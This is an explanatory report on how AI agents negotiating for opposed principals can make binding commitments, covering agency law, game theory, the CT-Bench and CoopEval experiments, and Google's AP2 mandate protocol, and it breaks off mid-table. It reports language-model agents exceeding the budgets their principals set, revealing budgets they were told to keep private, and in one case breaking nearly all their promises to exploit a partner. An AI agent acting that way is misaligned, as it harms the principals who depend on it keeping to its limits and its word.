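# Binding Commitments Between AI Agents That Negotiate for Different Principals

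## What has to be in place before two AI agents can bind their principals?

An AI agent is software built on a language model that takes actions for someone, such as searching, exchanging messages, filling in forms and paying. The principal is the person or organisation that the agent acts for and that its deals are meant to bind. People now use such agents to shop, and companies use them to bargain with suppliers, so both sides of a purchase may well be using agents. The two principals have opposed interests, since every dollar the buyer saves on the price is a dollar the seller loses. They might not read the terms until after their agents have agreed.

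*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, explains that once a firm authorises an agent to negotiate, the agent's offers, concessions and acceptances directly determine the contract terms and each side's share of the gains. It also notes that automation lets a firm bargain with suppliers it could never afford to negotiate with individually, which multiplies both good bargains and systematic errors.

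### A hotel booking

A traveller will pay at most $600 in total for a two-night hotel stay and will accept only a refundable booking. The hotel will not accept less than $420 for the stay. Each leaves the bargaining to an AI agent. The agents agree on a refundable booking at $510, and the traveller's agent pays by card.

Economists call the traveller's $600 and the hotel's $420 reservation prices, meaning the worst price at which each still prefers a deal to no deal. The trade creates a surplus equal to the gap between them, 600 − 420 = $180, and any price inside the gap gives each side some of it. A price of $510 splits the surplus equally, leaving the traveller 600 − 510 = $90 better off than without a deal and the hotel 510 − 420 = $90 better off.

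Nothing guarantees that outcome, even if both agents aim for an equal split, because neither can see the other side's reservation price. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) shows that two agents can apply the same fairness rule and still fail to trade, because each applies it to its own estimate of what the purchase is worth to the buyer. Suppose both agents know the hotel's floor, but the hotel's agent wrongly estimates that the traveller would pay $700. Splitting the surplus equally based on that estimate gives a price of $560. The traveller's agent uses the true figure and gets $510. If each insists on half the surplus it calculates, there is no booking and the actual surplus of $180 is lost.

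### Authority, mandates and attribution

The legal meaning of "agent" is older than its use in AI. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to have another act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. The agent then owes the principal a duty of loyalty. A lawyer acting for a client is a standard example. Software cannot consent or owe loyalty. In *An Overview of Agency Doctrine*, DeMott and Tan (2025) caution that what people call "agents" in commerce and in other academic fields does not necessarily meet the legal definition.

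In US law, the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 1999) defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that initiates actions or responds to electronic records without review by an individual. The official comments treat such a program as a tool, whose user is generally responsible for the results. They also anticipate that artificial intelligence might produce programs able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and leave courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

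Authority is what a principal has allowed an agent to do, and lawyers distinguish two kinds. Actual authority covers whatever the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has communicated to it. Apparent authority exists when the other party reasonably believes that the agent has authority, and that belief traces back to something the principal said or did. As DeMott and Tan explain, an agent's own conduct cannot ordinarily create apparent authority. If courts apply that rule to software, the hotel can rely very little on a message from the traveller's agent saying that it is authorised to book rooms, and needs that assurance from the traveller.

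One way to prove an agent's authority is a mandate, a signed digital record of what its principal has authorised it to buy or pay. An open mandate sets limits before there is a specific deal, such as two nights, at most $600, refundable. Each limit is called a constraint, and a verifier can check it with ordinary code. A closed mandate approves one specific deal, such as these two nights at this hotel for $510. The hotel's $420 floor, by contrast, is an instruction to its own agent, which the hotel has good reason to keep private.

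Attribution is the legal step of treating an automated system's action as a particular person's. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) distinguishes it from authentication, which verifies who sent a message, and from liability, which concerns the legal consequences, in its *Draft guide to enactment of the Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024). A court could attribute the $510 booking to the traveller and still have to decide who bears the loss if the booking goes wrong.

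The last term, binding commitment, is a promise that someone other than the promiser can enforce, or that the promiser cannot undo. The hotel's agent makes a promise when it writes "we will hold the room". That promise becomes a binding commitment if a court can award damages against the hotel for breaking it, or if a card network can take the money back.

### From electronic data interchange to free-form bargaining

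Contracts between machines are decades old. Companies have long sent orders and invoices directly from one computer to another in standard formats, a practice called electronic data interchange. In 1979 the American National Standards Institute chartered a committee to write common formats for US industry. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws gave the example of an automaker whose computer receives information that falls within pre-programmed parameters and sends an order to a supplier. The supplier's computer checks the order against its own parameters, confirms it and processes the shipment, and no person looks at either message. UNCITRAL lists later forms, including website sales, "smart" devices that place their own orders, shopping bots and algorithmic trading platforms.

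Most automated contracting has involved little bargaining. Partners in electronic data interchange settle the message formats, and often the terms of trade, before their computers exchange anything. While drafting its model law, UNCITRAL found that businesses were using automated contracting mainly for routine, low-risk transactions and under frameworks the parties had already agreed. Its members expected that AI would eventually devise negotiation strategies and settle more sophisticated terms.

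Free-form negotiation by language models is new. Two agents can bargain in ordinary sentences over terms that nobody listed in advance, for principals who have never dealt with each other. For example, a hotel's agent might offer a late checkout if the traveller gives up the right to a refund, a trade that order forms have no field for. Language models are also harder to predict than rule-based ordering systems, because they may give different outputs for the same input.

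### Five conditions, and how each can fail alone

For the $510 booking to do what both principals wanted, five things must hold:

1. The hotel can tell whom the traveller's agent represents.
2. The agent stays within its limits.
3. The law treats the deal as a contract.
4. Someone can enforce it.
5. The deal serves each principal.

A small change to the booking can break any one of these five conditions and leave the other four intact, so meeting one does not mean all five are met.

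The first requirement is a way to verify identity. The traveller's agent accepts $510 and supplies card details, but no mandate. The traveller really did send it, the price is within the limit, a court that heard the facts would find a contract, the card network backs the payment, and the deal suits both sides. The hotel can't know any of this when its agent accepts, because a thief with the traveller's card number could have sent an identical message. According to the documentation of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard from Google, today's payment systems assume that a human is clicking "buy" on a trusted website, so existing payment protocols have no secure way to validate an agent's authenticity or its authority to transact. The traveller faces the same uncertainty about any software presented as the hotel's agent.

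Now suppose that the agents settle on a non-refundable booking at $430. The traveller's private instruction was "refundable only", but the signed record that the hotel received covers hotel bookings in general and doesn't mention refunds. Although the agent has broken its instruction, the hotel had good reason to believe, from the record the traveller signed, that the agent could accept this rate. A court applying the rules on apparent authority would probably hold the traveller to the booking. The traveller makes the trip and pays $80 less than in the original deal, but would have lost the $430 by cancelling.

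A limit that exists only in an agent's instructions may not hold. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain with one another over 50 real products, with each model playing both buyer and seller. The buyer's instructions gave it a budget and told it to reject any higher price. The rate at which buyers went over budget ranged from 0.36 percent for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. Every breach occurred when the budget was below the retail price. These models are well behind today's, so the rates are out of date, but the design is still flawed because only the model's own compliance keeps the buyer within budget.

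The legal condition can fail for a reason unrelated to software. Under the American Law Institute's rule, an individual can act through an agent only if they would have the legal capacity to act in person, and in most common-law systems a minor can withdraw from a contract like the refundable $510 booking. If the traveller is fifteen, the hotel cannot hold them to the deal in court, even though it knows whom it is dealing with, the agent has kept to its limits, the card network will process the payment and hear complaints, and the room is good value. Automation by itself is seldom the obstacle. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, drafted by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws and adopted by forty-nine of the fifty US states, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual reviewed their actions or the resulting terms, though ordinary contract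 law still applies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that today's purchasing agents can "probably" bind their users under the act.

A valid contract may be worth nothing in practice if enforcing it costs too much. Suppose the traveller's agent pays the $510 by irreversible transfer to a hotel company in another country, and the hotel gives the room to someone else. The traveller has a good legal claim, but a lawsuit abroad would cost more than $510. Had the agent paid by card, the traveller could have disputed the payment and asked for it to be reversed (a chargeback). The irreversible transfer binds the traveller more firmly than the hotel, whose promise binds only if someone is willing to spend more than the booking is worth to enforce it.

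In the final case, only the price changes, to $595. The traveller's agent disclosed the $600 maximum early on, and the hotel's agent offered a price just below it. The booking is refundable, authorised, valid and enforceable, and the traveller is $5 better off than with no room. The hotel keeps the other $175 of the surplus. Zhu and colleagues saw this pattern in their experiment. They told buyer agents not to reveal the budget unless necessary, but many revealed it anyway, and sellers then steered their offers toward the disclosed figure. Some buyers with generous budgets paid more than the list price.

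The price doesn't always reveal a bad deal. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines an agent with $5,000 to spend on a family holiday. It books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The family authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. She argues that a signature can prove what the user authorised, but not that the agent interpreted the user's preferences correctly or acted in the user's interest. Of the five conditions, this is the hardest to check by code, because much of what a principal wants is never written down as a constraint.

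### Recommending, paying and committing

The more a principal delegates, the more depends on the agent. The phrase "AI agents that shop" covers three quite different arrangements.

An agent may be limited to making recommendations. It finds the room and perhaps bargains the price down to $510, but the traveller personally makes the booking. The traveller is plainly the contracting party, so the hotel does not need to ask about the agent's authority. A poor recommendation can still cost the traveller money.

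An agent may pay after a person approves. The traveller sees the hotel, the dates, the refund terms and the $510 total, and confirms with a fingerprint. A traveller who reads the screen will catch a non-refundable rate or a price above $600, but cannot tell whether the hotel would have taken $450, because the screen does not show the offers the agent passed up.

An agent may also negotiate and commit alone. The traveller sets the limits on Monday, and the agent accepts $510 on Wednesday with nobody watching. Any protection for either principal then has to be in place before the agent commits or be available afterwards.

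AP2 has two modes in which the agent pays. In "Human Present" mode, the user sees the finished checkout and approves it. In "Human Not Present" mode, the user approves a set of constraints, and the agent assembles and approves a closed mandate that fits them. The party that verifies the deal receives a closed mandate in both modes, so the practical difference is whether the user or the software gave the final approval. Wagman thinks the move to the second mode is inevitable and desirable, arguing that an agent that needs permission for each purchase is little more than a quicker checkout. But the Future of Privacy Forum points out that under the US act, an individual may be able to cancel an automated transaction made in error if the system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the mistake. It cites this as one reason many platforms have kept a human confirmation step.

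By late 2026, the main consumer products allowed agents to pay once the customer approved. ChatGPT Wallet requires a security check for every purchase (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). The test version of Visa's arrangement with OpenAI also required customers' approval, according to Global News. Steele (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases entirely within preset limits. Business procurement is further along. In *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), PYMNTS described agents already negotiating supplier contracts and closing deals at scale while companies worked out how much authority to give them.

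## Why is a promise between agents not enough?

The agents have agreed on $510 for a refundable two-night stay. Suppose nothing backs this agreement except the messages they exchanged. No court will hear a complaint, no card network will return the money, and the two principals will never deal with each other again. The traveller can still decide whether to pay, and the hotel can still decide whether to provide the room.

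### What each side gains by breaking the deal

The table shows each side's gain or loss in dollars compared with having no deal. The traveller's figure comes first.

| | Hotel provides the room | Hotel withholds the room |
|---|---|---|
| **Traveller pays** | 90, 90 | −510, 510 |
| **Traveller does not pay** | 600, −420 | 0, 0 |

If both keep their promises, they split the $180 surplus. If the traveller pays but the hotel withholds the room, the hotel keeps both the $510 and the room. If the hotel provides the room but the traveller does not pay, the traveller gets a stay worth $600 for nothing and the hotel gives up a room worth $420 to it.

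Withholding the room is better for the hotel whatever the traveller does. It earns $510 instead of $90 if the traveller pays, and $0 instead of −$420 if the traveller doesn't. The difference is $420 in both cases, the value of the room it keeps. The traveller likewise gains $510, the price of the room, by not paying, whatever the hotel does. Game theorists say that withholding "dominates" performing, and they call a game with this structure a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does what is best for itself, so both end up with $0, although each would have earned $90 if both had performed.

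A large enough penalty for withholding changes this. Suppose the hotel loses an amount F whenever it withholds. Performing is then at least as good for the hotel as withholding if 90 ≥ 510 − F when the traveller pays, and if −420 ≥ 0 − F when the traveller doesn't. Both conditions reduce to F ≥ 420. The same calculation for the traveller gives a minimum penalty of $510. At exactly these amounts each side is indifferent, and any larger penalty makes performing strictly better.

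These figures assume that the penalty is certain. If a cheating hotel has only an even chance of facing it, the penalty has to be $840. A full refund of $510 keeps the hotel honest if the traveller gets it at least 82 percent of the time (420 ÷ 510). The calculation is the same whether the loss is imposed by a court, an arbitrator or an escrow service that holds the money until check-out.

In practice the two sides rarely act at the same moment. A traveller who pays on booking is at risk for weeks, because the hotel then compares $510 with $90. A traveller who foresees this does not pay, so a worthwhile booking never happens. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

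More messages between the agents won't help. The hotel's agent can write "we guarantee the room" whether or not the hotel means it, and the message doesn't change the payoffs. For this reason, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of ways to get language models to cooperate, excludes such "cheap talk" from its list of remedies.

### Repeat business and reputation

The prospect of future deals can take the place of a penalty. Suppose that after each stay there is a probability δ that the traveller returns to the same hotel on the same terms, and that either side stops dealing for good if the other cheats. A hotel that always performs expects to earn 90/(1 − δ) in total, while one that cheats earns 510 once. The hotel does better by performing if δ is at least 0.82. For the traveller, who can gain 600 by cheating, δ has to be at least 0.85, and few travellers are that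 likely to return to one hotel.

Reputation extends the threat, because other travellers can also refuse to deal with a hotel that cheated one of them. But *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI agents can start and stop at any time and so may lack the stable reputation that long-term reciprocity requires. A dishonest seller could run a new agent under a new name for every sale, collect $510 each time and drop the name before complaints accumulate. δ is zero for each of those names, so bad reviews would deter the seller only if they were linked to the principal or if a new name was expensive to get.

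### Tying one's own hands

The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1956 and 1960 that a player can do better by giving up options before the game begins. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, trace the study of commitment to him and give delegation as an example. A player can commit by handing the decision to an agent with an irreversible instruction. Suppose the traveller's agent has a cap of $450 that nobody can raise, and the hotel can verify this. The hotel accepts $450 because it would otherwise lose the booking. It gains $30, and the traveller gains $150. If the hotel has meanwhile tied its own agent to a minimum of $550, there is no booking.

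A one-sided commitment works less well when the problem is whether the parties will do what they agreed. If the hotel makes itself unable to withhold the room, the traveller still does better by not paying (600) than by paying (90). Each side needs to commit on condition that the other does too. Kalai and colleagues describe legal contracts this way, with each party's commitment to honour the contract depending on the other's.

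Conditional promises can contradict each other or leave the outcome undetermined. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements. In a prisoner's dilemma, if both players commit to copying each other, they might both cooperate or both defect. If one commits to copying and the other to doing the opposite, no outcome is consistent. Kalai and colleagues solve this by making each commitment respond to the other side's commitment as written, not to the resulting action. Every commitment must also produce a definite action against every commitment the other side could choose.

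They illustrate this with a divorce in which each spouse may hire a lawyer. A "flexible" lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and fights everyone else, while a "tough" one always fights. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, neither gains by switching. In the hotel example, a flexible representative performs only when it faces another flexible representative. If the hotel appoints any other kind, the traveller withholds payment and the hotel's gain drops from $90 to zero at best.

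The theorem by Kalai and colleagues covers every two-player game with finitely many strategies. With a suitable set of commitment devices, the players can reach in equilibrium any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what they could secure alone. The devices are voluntary, because either player can still play the game without one. Kalai and colleagues note that their devices are mathematical constructs and may not be "natural" in real life.

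*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the result to players with private information, such as the traveller's $600 and the hotel's $420. Each player reveals its information only to a counterpart that has made a matching commitment. Anyone who deviates faces punishment and learns nothing.

### Programs that read each other

Software offers a direct way to build a conditional commitment, because one program can read another. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considers a game in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and each program can read the other players' programs. For the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, he gives a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

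Suppose the traveller and the hotel both submit this program. The texts match, so both sides perform and each gains $90. If the hotel submits anything else, even a program that differs only in withholding the room, the texts no longer match. The traveller's program then withholds payment, and the hotel gains at most $0. The same is true for the traveller, so neither can gain by changing programs alone, and performance is an equilibrium even though the two will never meet again. One text can serve both sides, although they have different things to do, because Tennenholtz's general version checks which player it is running for and acts accordingly.

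He also proves that programs of this kind can support any feasible outcome in which each player gets at least what the others cannot prevent it from getting. Being able to commit therefore doesn't settle how the two sides share the surplus, and some of the possible outcomes are bad. In one equilibrium, the traveller always pays and the hotel fails to provide the room 15 percent of the time. The traveller's average gain is then 0.85 × 90 − 0.15 × 510 = 0, and the hotel's is $153.

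The basic program is also fragile. It compares text, so an extra space or a renamed variable makes it treat a cooperative partner as a cheat. Agents written separately by two companies would never match, even if both always kept their word. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that responds to behaviour instead. With a small probability it cooperates, and otherwise it simulates how the opponent's program would act towards it and copies the result. The small probability stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. If it is 5 percent, a traveller facing a hotel that always withholds loses $25.50 on average, and the hotel gains that amount, far less than the $90 it would earn by performing. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and favour simulation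 because it treats programs that behave identically the same way.

An agent built on a language model fits this theory poorly. Nobody can tell what it will do by inspecting its billions of parameters, a company might not show them to a competitor, and an operator can swap the model after an inspection.

### Why one-sided side payments can fail

Each side could also promise the other a bonus for performing. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2005) study players who can make binding offers of this kind before a game starts. They find that the outcome is not always efficient, even when everyone has full information and contracting costs nothing. Tewolde and colleagues cite them as showing that payments that players commit to unilaterally do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

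But each player picks the promise that suits it best. Suppose the traveller can bind itself to pay the hotel a bonus for providing the room, without asking the hotel first. A bonus of $421 is enough to make the hotel provide the room even if the traveller never pays the $510. The traveller pays the bonus, keeps the $510, and gains $179 instead of $90.

The hotel still provides the room in that case, but in other games cooperation itself breaks down. Suppose two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player loses 1. One player can promise the other slightly more than 1 for cooperating, then defect and keep almost 3. Both players have this incentive, so neither will stick to the promises that would have given them 2 each.

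Requiring both sides to accept a contract before it takes effect removes this problem. Suppose both accept a contract under which whoever performs collects $600 from the other. If both perform, the two payments cancel and each still gains $90. A hotel that withholds the room from a paying traveller loses $90 ($510 − $600), and a traveller who takes the room without paying gains nothing.

### What happened when agents wrote their own contracts

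Wyse and colleagues tested whether language models can write such contracts. In their game, CT-Bench, two players cross a board of sixteen coloured tiles and pay a chip of the matching colour for each step. One starts with red chips and the other with blue, so on many boards they need each other's chips. Reaching the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for every chip left, and a player who doesn't reach it gets nothing. Players can promise to pay for a partner's later steps, but they can refuse when the time comes, just as the hotel can once it has the traveller's money.

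The researchers compared this setting with three kinds of contract, which the players negotiated before moving:

- In a **code contract**, the players agree on which tiles each will pay for. A separate model, the judge, turns the agreement into a structured record, both players approve it, and the game then transfers the chips automatically. A player who has run out of the promised chips scores zero.
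- In a **plain-language contract**, the players negotiate over the same thing, but the conversation itself is the contract. The judge rereads it at every move and decides whether it covers the step.
- In a **points contract**, the players agree to hand over part of their final score if they reach the goal, and code enforces the transfer.

The six models were GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama Maverick, Llama Scout, Qwen-3-235B and Qwen-3-30B, all well behind the models of late 2026. In the main experiment, each was told to be selfish and played against a copy of itself on 80 boards. The table gives averages over the six models.

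| Contract | Joint reward (share of maximum) | Both players reached the goal | Non-binding promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 60% | 32% |
| Code | 0.89 | 79% | 29% |
| Plain language | 0.75 | 57% | 33% |
| Points | 0.78 | 62% | 30% |

Only the code contract made much difference. It helped mainly because players needed fewer voluntary promises and made 38 percent fewer of them. They broke the voluntary promises they still made about as often as they did without the contract. The averages also combine very different models. Without a contract, Haiku 4.5 broke 1 percent of its promises and Qwen-3-30B broke 94 percent.

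The delay between making a promise and keeping it seems to matter. In a second version of the game, players swapped chips on the spot, so nobody had to trust anyone, and the code contract raised the joint reward only from 0.81 to 0.84.

Games between copies of the same model are a poor guide to commerce, where the other side may use any model. Wyse and colleagues therefore also paired GPT-4.1 with Haiku 4.5 and with Qwen-3-30B on boards where each player needed the other. When Qwen-3-30B moved first and there was no contract, it let GPT-4.1 supply the chips for its steps and then stopped cooperating, breaking 96 of its 102 promises. Qwen-3-30B averaged 51.5 points and GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2. Under the code contract, both did better, with Qwen-3-30B averaging 65.2 and GPT-4.1 averaging 48.5 in the same positions. Under the points contract, GPT-4.1 averaged only 3.9, because that contract rewards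 a partner for helping but doesn't move any chips.

### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts compared

In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts with the alternatives in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They played these six models in every combination, so most matches were between different models, and instructed each to maximise its own points.

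In the repetition condition, the same players had an 80 percent chance of meeting again after each round. In the reputation conditions, partners changed every round but could see one another's recent records. A mediator was a third party that acted for whoever delegated to it, under a plan that everyone could read in advance. In the hotel example, it would pay and release the room if both sides delegated. If only one side delegated, it would withhold that side's payment or room. A contract set payments between players that depended on their actions. The models proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts, and a contract took effect only if every player accepted it.

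The scores below run from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The last column gives the result for a simulated population in which better-scoring models became more common over 1,000 steps.

| Mechanism | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with the records of earlier partners | 0.23 | – |
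| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediators, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all sustain cooperation among rational players, so the differences in how well these mechanisms worked come from how the models behaved. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, so none of them guarantees cooperation.

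Reputation did worst. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. If purchasing agents behave the same way, a seller has little reason to build a good record, and a strong reason to replace an agent that has a bad record with a new one.

The result for repetition is probably too favourable for a case like the hotel's. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cheats earns 3 instead of 2, and a 50 percent chance of meeting again is enough to deter cheating. The hotel booking needs an 82 to 85 percent chance, because the gain from cheating is much larger than the gain from one honest stay.

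In both experiments, the software also enforced every contract automatically by moving the chips or points, and no player could appeal, go bankrupt or disappear. The experiments therefore measure how well agents use a contract that is certain to be enforced, whereas agents outside the experiments have to find someone to enforce it.

### Forgetting as a commitment

In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) propose that software agents could commit to forgetting information, which people cannot do. They start with a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described. A buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but after inspecting it has no need to pay. A software agent could inspect the information, decide whether to buy it, and delete it if it chose not to.

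Forgetting can also strengthen a bargaining position. In one of their examples, a carpet seller asks $10,000 and a buyer offers $4,000. Each wastes time holding out to look stubborn before one gives in. If the buyer visibly forgets how long they have been bargaining, the seller can no longer impress the buyer by holding out, and there is an equilibrium in which the seller concedes at once. In another example, a shop serves the same customer on two days. The customer values the product at between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the shop doesn't know the figure. If the shop remembers the first day, the customer avoids buying early so as not to reveal a high value, and the shop earns 0.45 on average. If the shop forgets, it can charge 0.5 on both days and earn 0.5 on average.

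The proposal assumes that the other side can see that the agent has chosen to forget, and that nothing forgotten can come back later. The formal model also assumes that each player can use the technology only once. Because an operator could secretly keep a copy, Schlegel and Sun rely on trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that can prove to outsiders what code they are running. They acknowledge that researchers have demonstrated attacks on this hardware.

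Forgetting would solve only part of the problem in the hotel booking. If the talks failed, the traveller could be sure the hotel's agent would not remember the $600 maximum next time. But the agent could still use the figure during the talks, and forgetting would not make the hotel provide a room after the traveller had paid.

### Contracts in code and contracts in words

Code can enforce written terms exactly, but it cannot handle events those terms don't cover. A program can release $510 to the hotel at check-in, or return it if the traveller cancels before a set date, without anyone's judgement. If a pipe bursts and the hotel offers a room in its sister property across town, a program with no rule for substitute rooms might pay the hotel in full or refund the traveller in full, depending on which event it registers first. A smaller gap appeared in a CT-Bench negotiation between two copies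 of GPT-4.1, where the draft contract left out one tile on a player's route. Code would have carried out the draft as written and left that player stranded with no points, but the player noticed the omission and asked for a correction before agreeing.

A clause in ordinary language, such as "the hotel will provide a comparable room", covers the burst pipe and many other problems. But someone has to decide what "comparable" means, and the parties will disagree about that only once one of them has something to lose.

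CT-Bench's poor result for plain-language contracts doesn't settle the matter. The judge seems to have read them well. It approved 1,155 moves and was wrong about 3, although that count leaves out any valid claims it rejected. The bigger problem was that players with plain-language contracts made about half as many further offers as those with code contracts. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both kinds of contract covered only about 1.3 per player, so the players had to keep trading. When players with plain-language contracts declined to trade, they cited the contract as their reason 94 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent under code.

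The game also suits code contracts because every tile is visible from the start and nothing unexpected can happen, so the main advantage of ordinary language doesn't matter. Wyse and colleagues expect code contracts to do less well in volatile settings, where nobody can foresee every outcome.

Even the code contract in CT-Bench needed an interpreter, because the judge had to turn the agents' conversation into a structured record. But both players saw that record and could reject it before it bound them. Under the plain-language contract, they learned how the judge read their agreement only when one of them tried to move.

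## How does an agent prove whom it acts for and what it may do?

Before a court, a card network or a program can enforce the $510 booking, it needs evidence of who agreed to it. The agents' own messages are poor evidence, since an impostor could send the same ones. Three separate facts need proof:

- The traveller's agent is software from a known provider.
- This traveller authorised it to make this booking.
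- The hotel's agent can commit the hotel.

A well-known shopping agent may be running on a stolen account, and a traveller who has properly authorised an agent may still be dealing with a fake hotel. AP2, which Google announced in September 2025, deals mainly with the traveller's authorisation. Other schemes identify the agent. Verifying the hotel has received the least attention.

### Signatures, hashes and selective disclosure

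A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign a record. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this private key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the record since. This doesn't show who owns the key, so the hotel still needs a reason to believe that it belongs to the traveller.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a record. Changing $510 to $511 in the record produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second record with the same hash. A signed record can therefore refer to a long document by including only its hash.

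Selective disclosure uses hashes to hide parts of a signed record. Suppose the traveller approves three hotels. The signed record holds a separate hash for each hotel, with random data mixed in so that nobody can identify a hotel by hashing likely names. The agent reveals only the entry for the hotel it is booking. That hotel recomputes the hash and finds it in the signed record, without learning which other hotels the traveller approved.

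### Five roles and two mandates

The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the work among five roles. One company can fill several of them.

| Role | In the hotel booking | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | The traveller's agent | Finds the room and presents the mandates |
| Trusted surface | A confirmation screen on the traveller's phone | Shows the traveller what they are approving and creates the signed mandates |
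| Credential provider | The digital wallet that holds the traveller's card | Checks the authority to pay and releases a payment token |
| Merchant | The hotel | Signs the final terms and checks the authority to book |
| Merchant payment processor | The company that handles the hotel's card payments | Checks that the payment belongs to this booking |

The payment token replaces the card details and works only for the approved purchase. The card network and the bank that issued the card also take part in the payment.

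AP2 splits the traveller's authorisation into two records. The Checkout Mandate goes to the hotel and proves that the agent may buy this stay. The Payment Mandate goes to the wallet, the payment processor and sometimes the card network, and proves that the agent may pay for it, so the payment companies don't need to see what the traveller bought. Each mandate has an open and a closed form.

### When the traveller approves the final booking

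In "Human Present" mode, only the closed mandates are necessary. The booking goes as follows:

1. The agents agree on $510. The hotel writes the final terms into a record called a checkout and signs it with the hotel's key.
2. The traveller's agent drafts the two closed mandates and passes them to the trusted surface.
3. The trusted surface displays the booking and the payment. The traveller confirms with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates with the traveller's key.
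4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the wallet, which checks the traveller's signature and returns a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the hotel. The hotel checks the traveller's signature and confirms that the mandate contains the checkout it signed.
6. The hotel passes the token to its payment processor, which checks the Payment Mandate inside it and processes the payment.

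Both mandates contain the hash of the hotel's signed checkout, which ties them together. If the hotel replaces the $510 checkout with one for $560 after the traveller has signed, neither mandate matches the new checkout's hash and the payment fails. The same check prevents a thief from using a stolen Payment Mandate for a different purchase.

The hash also protects the traveller's privacy, provided nobody can guess what was hashed. A payment company could try to find out which room the traveller booked by asking the hotel for quotes on several rooms, hashing each signed quote and looking for a match. AP2 therefore requires a signature method with a random element, so signing the same terms twice gives two different hashes.

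The hotel and the payment processor each reply with a signed receipt. The hotel's receipt gives an order number if the hotel accepts the mandate or an error code if it refuses. The processor's receipt does the same for the payment. Each receipt contains the hash of the mandate it answers. The mandates show what the traveller approved, and the receipts show that the other side received it and whether they accepted it, which could matter in a dispute.

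According to AP2, an ordinary online checkout can often replace this procedure. If the traveller is already looking at a trusted screen, that screen can communicate with the hotel directly. Mandates are more useful when the traveller is absent.

### When the agent books alone

In "Human Not Present" mode, the traveller signs the limits on Monday and the agent completes the booking on Wednesday. On Monday, the agent tells the traveller how it understands the task and drafts two open mandates. The traveller reviews them on the trusted surface, which signs them with the traveller's key.

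Both open mandates name the agent's public key. Only software with the matching private key can use them, so a thief who copies the files can't use them without that key. The mandates also carry an expiry time, and AP2 recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish the job. The examples in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* expire after one hour, but the traveller's mandates have to last until Wednesday.

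When the hotel signs the $510 checkout, the agent creates the two closed mandates and signs them with its own key. It then presents each one together with its open counterpart. In simplified form, the four records look like this:

```
OPEN CHECKOUT MANDATE      signed with the traveller's key
  allowed merchant         this hotel
  line item                two nights at the refundable rate
  cnf                      the agent's public key
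  exp                      midnight on Wednesday

OPEN PAYMENT MANDATE       signed with the traveller's key
  amount range             up to 60000 US cents
  allowed payee            this hotel
  reference                hash of the open Checkout Mandate
  cnf, exp                 as above

CLOSED CHECKOUT MANDATE    signed with the agent's key
  checkout_jwt             the hotel's signed checkout ($510)
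  checkout_hash            hash of that checkout
  sd_hash                  hash of the open Checkout Mandate

CLOSED PAYMENT MANDATE     signed with the agent's key
  transaction_id           same value as checkout_hash
  payee                    this hotel
  payment_amount           51000 US cents
  payment_instrument       the traveller's card
  sd_hash                  hash of the open Payment Mandate
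```

The agent's signature counts because the traveller's signed record names the agent's key. Without that record, the signature would prove very little, because any program can generate a key and sign with it. The next table shows what each party checks in the two modes.

| Who checks | Traveller approves the booking | Agent books alone |
|---|---|---|
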